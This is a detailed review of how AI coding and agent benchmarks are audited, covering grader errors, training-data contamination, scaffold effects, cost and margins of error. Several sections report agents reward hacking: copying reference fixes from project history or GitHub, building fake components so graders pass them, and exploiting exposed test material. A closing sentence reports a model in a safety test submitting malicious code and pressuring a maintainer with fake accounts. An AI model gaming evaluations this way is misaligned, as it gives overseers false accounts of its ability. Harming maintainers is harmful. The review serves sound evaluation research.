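The low error rates come from Datacurve itself, but outsiders can check part of the work. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each task's reference solution through that task's grader, which took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. All 113 failed at first because Kim's computer lacked a required component, and four still failed after Kim fixed that. Kim could not tell whether the cause was a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the software since its release, so those four tasks can't be trusted until the cause is found.

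The newest approach is to have models audit the tasks. Tu and colleagues' tool, BenchGuard, gives a model the instructions, reference solution, grader and environment settings, and prompts it to find contradictions. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Experts had re-reviewed another set of 50 biology tasks and revised 17 to fix 24 issues. Five models together found 83.3% of those issues, and auditing all 50 tasks cost less than $15. A single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 54.2% in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so much of the benefit came from combining several models.

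Wang and colleagues' own auditor flagged both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without seeing OpenAI's post. But when it read only the task files, it found major flaws in far fewer tasks than OpenAI's reviewers did. It found them in 21 of Verified's tasks, compared with OpenAI's 82, and in 85 of Pro's, compared with 200 or 249. Part of the difference is that Wang and colleagues reserved "major" for tasks where even an expert could hardly tell from the prompt what the tests require. Giving the auditor records of agents' attempts helped it find more. On the benchmarks where they tried both methods, only about half of the major issues it found with the records were ones it had also rated major without them.

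The auditor also raises false alarms. People who checked 56 of its major findings fully confirmed 73% of them and at least partly confirmed 91%. On Verified, where the auditor had the records, they fully confirmed 23 of 25. Removing the tasks it flagged raised agents' average score on Verified by 9.9%, but some of those tasks may still have been fair, since removing any group of difficult tasks would raise the average.

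## Do high scores reflect skill, or memory and shortcuts?

Even a perfect grader would check only the finished work, so it would pass a correct patch whether the agent worked out the fix, remembered it from training or copied it during the test. Researchers can usually spot copying in the transcript of a run, but memory often doesn't show up there, so they have had to look for it indirectly.

### How solutions get into training data

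SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, and AI companies train models on public code. A company could therefore train a model on the answers even if it deleted every copy of SWE-bench from its training data. For example, later versions of Django contain the fixes that the Django tasks require, and the release notes describe many of them.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites two earlier estimates of the overlap between SWE-bench and models' training data. Aleithan and colleagues found that 94% of SWE-bench's issues were older than the training cut-offs of common models. Zhou and colleagues searched the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model, and found duplicates of 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

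A model can benefit from its training data without having memorised a patch. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter, "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while reasoning about the task, recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2, which OpenAI traces to the release notes. An engineer who knew only the older code would have had to guess the name.

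### What models can recall

GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which made the company suspect contamination. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details, changing its approach as it went. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. Because GPT-5 had the solution and might reveal it, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaked hints.

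All three models reproduced an original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. The published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash got only a task ID, and returned details of the description and the patch for a bug in how Django checks usernames. This is hard to explain without memory of the task.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from astropy word for word. But these are lines that the fix deletes, so the model could have learned them from any older copy of astropy.
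- GPT-5.2 got a short hint about a missing username and produced the exact condition that the fix adds, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. However, it put the condition a few lines too early, where it would make Django reject some valid logins.

OpenAI's results show that contamination exists, but not how many points it adds. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but doesn't say how much more likely, or how many tasks each model recalled. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. Some passes on these tasks may have been lucky guesses, and memory may also have helped with easier tasks, so contamination could add more or less than 6.2 points.

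### How many points does memory add?

Jimenez and colleagues made the first attempt to test whether memory raises scores. They compared results on tasks from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites their conclusion, that difficulty does not correlate with the date of the fix, as a reason to think contamination has a limited effect. This is now weak evidence. The best model in 2023 resolved under 5% of the tasks even when given the right files, so memory can have added very little to its score, and the comparison doesn't include models trained since.

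Prathifkumar and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the text of an issue from SWE-bench Verified and asked which files the fix would change. The researchers considered this logically impossible without memory, because the models saw no code or file names. They ran the same test on issues from five popular Python projects in BeetleBox that aren't in Verified, and on issues from SWE-rebench, which keeps adding newer ones. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in percent, and those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar.

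| Source of the issues | Named every changed file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| BeetleBox | 12.2 | 43.0 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4 | 34.9 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0 | 34.0 |

The paper emphasises the first column, where the model did about five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. Much of that gap may come from the size of the fixes. On Verified the scores in the two columns are similar, which suggests that most fixes change a single file. On the other sets the scores differ widely, so the fixes probably change several files, and naming all of them is harder whether or not the model is relying on memory. The second column is a fairer comparison, and there the model did roughly twice as well on Verified.

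The twofold gap may exist because the models remembered the projects rather than the tasks. When the researchers added a list of the project's files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file for 83.6% of the Verified issues and 87.2% of the January SWE-rebench issues, so Verified's advantage over that set disappeared. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* had earlier reported a similar pattern with other models. According to Prathifkumar and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's o3 named the faulty file for 76% of tasks from the issue alone, while accuracy on projects outside SWE-bench stayed below 53%.

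Another way to measure memory is to disguise the task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the issues, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing what the software does. For example, Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". An agent that relied only on reading the code should do about as well as before.

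| Model | Original (%) | Disguised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 |

The last row has the largest drop partly because that model attempted only the 300 tasks that had shown the most evidence of leakage.

Most of the drop in scores came from renaming. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered one model's score by 2.0 points and did not lower the other two. If the models had mainly memorised the benchmark's questions, rewording should have lowered scores more. They seem to depend on familiarity with the code of Django and the other projects. In one case, an agent took 37 actions to fix a bug in the original code and 217 in the disguised version, but submitted the same patch.

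Whether this counts as contamination depends on the claim the score is used to support. A programmer who has worked on Django for years also knows where things are in its code, and that knowledge is useful for work on Django. It doesn't carry over to a company's private code, where many buyers of coding agents want to use them.

Scores might also drop because the new names are less helpful. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but the model solved only 19 tasks each time. A drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

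Models can quickly become familiar with newly written tasks too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 89 tasks from DeepSWE, whose tasks were not taken from existing fixes, with versions whose requirements or starting code had changed slightly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, and the comparison includes no model known never to have seen the originals, so the drops can't be attributed entirely to memory.

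The same paper found more specific signs in Terminal-Bench 4.0. On nine of 63 tasks from the benchmark, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated a rule that appears only in the hidden tests, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. In the paper's main example, which asks for a tune to be harmonised in the style of Bach, the model listed the vocal ranges that the tests check. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for these voices, so this example alone proves little, but the increase from one task to nine is harder to explain by general knowledge.

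*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also estimates the effect of leakage in points, though for question-and-answer tests instead of agent benchmarks. It examined four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. When ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued writing after its answer, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, along with their reference solutions. Marking every leaked item wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four to last. The true effect of the detected leaks is probably smaller than 16.6 points, because the model could have answered some of those items anyway. Two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points each, so this much leakage is not inevitable.

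### Has AgentClinic leaked?

AgentClinic's exam-based cases come from MedQA, whose questions and answers have been public for years. Schmidgall and colleagues argue that the weak correlation between models' MedQA scores and their scores in the simulated clinic is evidence against leakage. If models were recalling memorised answers, the ones that did best on the exam questions should also have done best with the simulated patients.

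The argument makes it unlikely that memory of the exam determines most of the ranking. But a correlation depends only on how models compare with each other, so it wouldn't change if leakage raised every model's clinic score by ten points. Some models also lost marks in the clinic because they ran out of turns, which can't happen in a multiple-choice exam. This would weaken the correlation however much the models remembered.

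The models' lower scores on real hospital records don't settle the question, because either leakage or the larger amount of data in those cases could explain them.

Altering the cases would be a more direct test. In the pulmonary embolism script, for example, a doctor could change the scan and blood results to point to a heart attack but keep the patient's age, the dog walk and the smoking history. A model that had memorised the original might still diagnose a pulmonary embolism.

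### Solutions within reach

An agent may not need to remember a solution if it can find one while it works. Shao and colleagues audit this in three steps. They ask whether the benchmark left a shortcut within the agent's reach, whether the agent used it, and whether the agent got credit as a result. Where they can compare scores with and without the shortcut, they calculate the inflation:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

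Researchers found that agents could take a shortcut in 24 of AutoLab's 36 long research and engineering tasks. Eight of these tasks exposed material or settings that should have stayed hidden, and 11 had a weakness in the evaluation pipeline, the programs that run and score the work. Better isolation and scoring could fix these 19 tasks without changing what the agent has to do. Of the other five, four had publicly known answers and one had test data that was too predictable.

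Two thirds of AutoLab's tasks were therefore exposed, but agents didn't necessarily cheat on all of them. The paper's abstract blurs this distinction by calling the figure evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", while its appendix describes agents that wrote genuine solutions although a shortcut was available. In five cases from other benchmarks where Shao and colleagues could calculate G, it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had no comparison score for most runs, so these figures show how severe inflation can be but not how severe it usually is. The value of 1.00 came from a case where the grader gave full marks to an empty submission, which the agent had done nothing to cause.

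Agents have often used shortcuts on SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) collected transcripts in which agents found the existing fix in the project's history or online. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how common this was. A model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without being told which had passed. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

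Jain then removed the project history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score (63% of 87.1), but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) once GitHub was blocked. An agent that copies an answer may therefore be able to do the task on its own, but we can't tell from its score. These reruns also don't rule out memory, because blocking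 internet access doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

The problem grew as models improved, and then seems to have shrunk. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to review successful attempts on the original SWE-bench Pro. It counted a violation only if the transcript showed that the agent had deliberately exploited the benchmark. The table gives the share of passed tasks with a violation.

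| Anthropic model | Violations (%) | OpenAI model | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | GPT-5.1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73 | GPT-5.6-Sol | 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11 | GPT-6 Astra | 0 |

Luo and colleagues don't read the last row as better behaviour, because the newest models may have had fewer chances to exploit the benchmark. The transcripts came from existing test runs, which differed in whether the agent could reach the internet or the project's history. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had exploited the benchmark on 12 of those. But differences in which tasks the models passed explain little of the decline, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

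### What the remedies cost

Private tasks are the most direct protection against memory, and OpenAI calls for more of them. In its GDPVal benchmark, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, which OpenAI describes as resource-intensive. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the tests. They could find the unfair tests in Verified and Pro only because they could read them, and the same faults in a private benchmark might go unnoticed for years. The protection is also incomplete, because anyone who tests a commercial model through its maker's servers sends the tasks to that company.

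*Newly written tasks* avoid the main weakness of borrowed ones because no fix exists online before the benchmark's release. If the tasks are made public, this protection starts to weaken that day, as the DeepSWE results suggest. Choosing less familiar projects also helps for a while. Deng and colleagues presented SWE-bench Pro as contamination-resistant in September 2025. Five months later, OpenAI found some contamination in it, but in fewer tasks than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

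*Regularly refreshed tasks*, as in SWE-rebench, protect against memory if researchers count only issues newer than the model, but this leaves small samples. The September 2025 set that Prathifkumar and colleagues used has 50 issues, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points on the 500 tasks of Verified. Each new set may also be easier or harder than the last. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.3% on the newer tasks, but these two scores alone don't show how much of the gap is due to memory and how much to difficulty.

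*Isolated environments* can block shortcuts but don't address memorisation. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues cut the agent off from everything except the model it runs on. They also graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project, because some agents that could not download a component made a fake one, which the old grading would have accepted. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which included 404 hours of work by 23 engineers. Claude Opus 5 then resolved 99.4% of the remaining 642. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up can't prevent memorisation, and the fixes the tasks ask for are all older than the models, so memory may still have contributed to that score.

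*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 100 of the V2 tasks and found 23 whose tests still accepted a wrong fix, such as code that handles only the tested cases. It supplied a stricter test for each.

Isolation is also easy to get wrong. Luo and colleagues describe a task where a repair blocked the recorded route to the hidden material, and the old exploit failed when repeated. But one of seven attempts by new agents reached the same material another way. They recommend testing every repair with new attempts, which adds to the cost. Isolation also makes the test less realistic, because programmers normally read documentation and search the web. Jain accepts that some benchmarks should allow this, provided their designers decide what to measure and report the set-up with the score.

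*Reviewing transcripts* lets agents keep their tools and can catch shortcuts that nobody thought to block, but its accuracy depends on the reviewer. The judge model used by Shao and colleagues reviewed 53 science-task transcripts that people had also labelled. It caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine solutions. It flagged none of the remaining three, in which the agent had answered from memory without using any tools.

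## How much of a score is due to the model?

Even if the grader is right, the answers haven't leaked and the agent takes no shortcuts, the score depends on more than the model. The scaffold affects it, as do the time and money the agent could spend and luck, both in which tasks were chosen and in how each attempt went.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Researchers can measure the effect of the scaffold by changing it while keeping the model the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, collected such scores for SWE-bench Verified. CAIS tried two scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro, and Dan and colleagues tried three on its repaired version, V2. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a corrected version of CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The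 table gives the lowest and highest score for each model, in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.7 (developer's own) | 10.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 50.5 (Terminus-2) | 54.7 (Codex) | 4.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 (Terminus-2) | 52.1 (Codex) | 14.7 |
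| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 96.0 (Pi) | 97.7 (OpenCode) | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 84.1 (Pi) | 91.6 (OpenCode) | 7.5 |
| CORE-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 51.3 (CORE-Agent) | 94.9 (Codex) | 43.6 |

Mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2 give the model a command line and little else, while Codex is OpenAI's own coding agent. The score differences between scaffolds vary too much for any fixed correction to convert a score in one scaffold into a score in another. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet comparison is weaker evidence because its scores come from different sources, whose other settings may not match. The Kimi K3 comparison is also weaker because the model scored so close to 100% that a better scaffold had little room to help.

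The CORE-Bench gap is fairly clearly due to how often GPT-5.4 read answers off an image of a chart, which it did in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent and 1% in Codex. Across all the models, reading a chart worked 93% of the time after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time as a fallback when it hadn't. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, scoring 49 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4. In a third scaffold, OpenCode, GPT-5.4 was ahead by one task, though with a higher reasoning setting.

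Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. They note that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro in one standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Anthropic's Claude Code. They say they would be proved wrong if testing each model in each scaffold showed that the choice of model made more difference.

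Dan and colleagues later ran such a grid, with three models in three scaffolds. The model explained 2.65% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the scaffold only 0.29%. But much of the model's share probably comes from Inkling, which was clearly the weakest of the three, and the claim is only about models of similar ability. The other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, differed by 0.9 points on average, and switching scaffolds moved their scores by 1.7 and 0.9 points. For those two models, the choice of model and the choice of scaffold had similarly small effects.

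### One scaffold for all, or each developer's best?

CAIS runs every model in the same scaffold, Terminus-2, so that a difference in scores can't come from one model having better tools. But a uniform scaffold can suit some models better than others, as CORE-Agent did. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5.4 scored lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in Terminus-2 than in Anthropic's own report.

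The argument for using each developer's own scaffold is that it comes closer to showing what the model can do, and that many customers will use the model that way. A bare command line might make GPT-5.4 nano look much weaker than it is in practice. But the developer's scaffold doesn't always produce the highest score. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about the software that runs AI models for users, compared the two approaches on 53 tasks with three runs each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in Codex and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code.

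A uniform scaffold seems better for comparing models, while the developer's own scaffold seems better for choosing a product. Publishing both scores, as CAIS did for the GPT-5.4 models, shows readers how much the score depends on the scaffold. Anyone who publishes a score should at least say which scaffold produced it, as Zhang and colleagues argue.

### What accuracy costs

An agent's developer can also raise its accuracy by letting it try more often. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by comparing three elaborate agents with some very simple ones on HumanEval's short programming exercises. The elaborate agents debug their code, reflect on their mistakes or explore alternative solutions. One simple agent asked the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, and made the model's output slightly more random each time.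 Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best elaborate agent's. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than this simple agent, and the third cost over 50 times as much.

They concluded that evaluations should plot accuracy against cost. The agents worth considering are on the *Pareto frontier*, where no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. Without cost figures, developers might credit a gain to clever planning when it came from extra attempts. HumanEval is a limited example because it supplies tests that the agent can use to decide when to stop trying, and many real tasks don't.

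They also distinguished companies choosing an agent, which need the price in dollars, from researchers comparing models, who may prefer a measure such as computing power because prices change for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release.

The same group built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) partly to put this into practice. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total. HAL's software records the cost of each run and cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading the runs across hundreds of virtual machines.

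The most expensive model was on the Pareto frontier of score and cost in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost about a hundredth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.1, was on it in seven. A very cheap model can be on the frontier with a low score, so this doesn't mean Gemini 2.0 Flash is a good agent for those seven. The results are more useful for choosing between models with similar scores. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

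Two of HAL's findings are weaker than they first appear. Its abstract says that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but that count, 21 of 36 comparisons, includes ties. The results do show that more reasoning often didn't improve accuracy. HAL also illustrates the effect of scaffolds with two web agents that cost $171 and $1,577 and scored within two points of each other. The agents also used different models, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold.

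HAL's comparison of specialised and general scaffolds isolates the scaffold's effect better because it used the same models with both. The scaffold built for the benchmark did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Limits on time or turns also affect scores, as they did for GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro and for the doctor models in AgentClinic. Dan and colleagues stopped every attempt after 50 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash hit that limit on 78 of the 642 tasks, but 65 of its unfinished patches passed, so the limit lowered its score by at most two percentage points.

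### How large is the margin of error?

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that an agent might face, and a different sample would give a different score. For a score s on n independent tasks, the usual estimate of this error is

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

A score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

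Suppose a rival scores 82%. If the two agents had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points, which is larger than the two-point lead. Two equally good agents would then differ by at least that much about 40% of the time.

But both agents attempted the same tasks, so we can use a *paired comparison*, which counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. On a 500-task benchmark, a two-point lead is ten tasks. If the leader alone solved 30 tasks and the other alone solved 20, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points and the lead could easily be luck. If the split was 15 to 5, the standard error is 0.9 points, and equally good agents would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two scores alone, so leaderboards need to publish results for each task.

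Dan and colleagues did this for Kimi K3. It solved 17 tasks only in OpenCode and 6 only in Pi, a difference of 1.7 points. The difference is statistically significant when paired, but would not be if the runs had used separate tasks. Because this was one of nine such comparisons, it is still fairly weak evidence that OpenCode suits the model better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers report paired differences with their standard errors. It also gives a formula for questions that come in related groups, which matters for SWE-bench because many of its tasks come from Django. If an agent's results on the Django tasks tend to be correlated, the simpler formula, which treats tasks as independent, gives too small a margin of error.

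AgentClinic's margins of error are easy to misread. Schmidgall and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.1% ± 3.3 on the 215 exam-based cases. The formula for the standard error of a proportion also gives 3.3 points, so the printed margin is one standard error. The 95% interval is about twice as wide, and their appendix gives it as 55% to 68%. Claude's 10.5-point lead over GPT-4 is probably real, but Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are within 2.9 points of each other, so their order could be due to chance. The appendix also seems to misprint the interval for Mixtral, which scored 37.1%, as 25% to 38%, when the formula gives about 31% to 44%.

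For the 120 image cases, the printed margin for Claude is ± 2.2, half of what the formula gives. According to the appendix, the margins come from multiple runs. Repeating the same 120 cases reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it can't show how the model would do on other cases.

Smaller samples make scores less precise. AgentBench's card game has 20 test games, so an agent that wins half of them has a win rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22 points either way. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on τ-bench by up to 26.7 points, but that difference was four tasks out of 15, each attempted once.

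### Why the same agent gets different scores

An agent's score on the same tasks changes from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two scaffolds, with two settings for randomness, ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Scores still varied when the model was set to always pick its most likely next token, because small rounding differences in the computation can change which token that is.

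One early difference can change the rest of an attempt. On a Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. Then one wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file, and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other wrote "Let me check", searched a whole directory, and solved the task.

The standard error above already includes this variation for a single run, and averaging several runs reduces that error. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, a developer needs nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement on these tasks, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging can cut the error in a paired comparison on HumanEval from about 4 points to 1 or 2. Averaging makes less difference when an agent nearly always succeeds or fails on the same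 tasks.

### Once, at least once, or every time?

The average score doesn't show whether an agent can be relied on for a particular task. For that, researchers report two other figures. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k tries, and *pass^k* is the share that it solves in all k. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent try, then for that task

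pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

The benchmark's figures are averages over all tasks, so two agents with the same average can perform very differently on individual tasks.

| Agent | One try | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks and never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The first agent is better for work that nobody checks, provided its user knows which tasks it can do. The second is better if a test can pick out the successful attempt.

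Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, solved 34.4% of tasks on one try, 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% all five times. With the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved about 88% at least once and about 0.5% every time. A stronger model, Devstral 2, solved 63.5% on one try, 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. The paper's introduction describes gaps of "up to 24.9 percentage points" between the best and worst cases, but that figure is the largest difference between the one-try and at-least-once rates. For DeepSWE-preview, the at-least-once and every-time rates differ by 37.4 points.

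Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in GAIA and in a checked subset of τ-bench. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. All the models, including recent ones, had low consistency. Their broader reliability score, which also covers factors such as robustness to reworded instructions, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more.

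Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Another possible reason is that an agent that always fails also gets a consistency score of 1, so a weak model can look consistent because the tasks are too hard for it. Nadgir and colleagues found the opposite pattern on CORE-Bench, where the most accurate of five agents was also the most consistent. The five agents succeeded in 93% of runs, which left little room for inconsistency.

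Some leaderboards now report more than a single run. Epoch AI lists DeepSWE results from four runs of every task in one scaffold. Its data include the share of tasks solved at least once in four tries, the run-to-run margin and the average cost.

### What would a person score?

None of the three benchmarks includes a measured human score. Without such a score, it is hard to tell a difficult AgentBench task from a badly designed one.

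SWE-bench has better evidence of human performance, because a programmer fixed every issue. But that isn't equivalent to a human score of 100%, because the programmers often knew the project well and could discuss the fix with its maintainers, and the selection process kept only tasks whose gold patch passed the tests. For V2, engineers who hadn't seen the gold patch implemented the rewritten instructions, and Dan and colleagues released a task only if that solution passed. This shows that a person can solve those tasks from the text, but not how often a typical engineer would succeed on a first attempt or how long it would take.

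The lack of a comparable human score matters most for AgentClinic. Schmidgall and colleagues cite an expert score of 87% on MedQA, but its questions are multiple-choice and supply all the facts. Doctors limited to 20 short exchanges with a simulated patient, and given no list of answers, might score well below 87%, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.1% could be better or worse than a doctor's result on the same cases. To find out, doctors would have to work through the cases under the same limits, with the same moderator judging their answers. Because doctors differ from one another, a sample of only a few would have a wide margin of error.

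Nadgir and colleagues ran a small study of people doing the kind of work that CORE-Bench tests. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex. When working alone, they took 2.1 times as long and hit the three-hour limit in five of 25 sessions. They never hit the limit with the agent. The study had no verified answers to check against, so it measured speed but not accuracy.

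## Does a high coding score predict useful work?

SWE-bench Verified covers only a small part of a programmer's job. Brand and Denain found that Django supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks and that the five largest projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. According to an Amazon analysis they cite, 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

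Most of the fixes are also small. The engineers who screened the tasks for OpenAI estimated how long each fix would take an experienced programmer who knew the project.

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

An agent that solved every task rated at under an hour and none of the others would score 91%. The time estimates may be too low, because when METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the first row, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks are too few to correct the estimates for all 500, and those engineers may not have known the projects well.

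Much of this comes from how researchers built the benchmark. Its tasks come from merged pull requests with tests, which tend to fix small, isolated bugs. The screening then removed issues with unclear descriptions, including some that a programmer could have solved with more context.

Brand and Denain concluded in 2025 that saturation would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small to medium issues in Python projects. The best scores have since passed 95%. Contamination weakens that evidence, and even without contamination the conclusion would cover only a narrow type of work.

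### What the tasks leave out

Before programmers write code, somebody has to find out what users need and choose a design. Afterwards, colleagues review the code and somebody maintains it, often for years. A SWE-bench task starts with a user's description of the problem and ends with the agent's patch. The score therefore doesn't show whether an agent would ask a useful question about a vague request, respond well to a reviewer or write code that other people can easily change.

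Some newer benchmarks use longer and more complicated tasks. SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE require larger code changes, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has long, multi-step tasks in which the agent has to use several tools. MindStudio, an AI software vendor, lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of about 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These benchmarks still do little to test how an agent works with people.

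A pass rate also doesn't show whether an agent acted harmfully or dishonestly during a task. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

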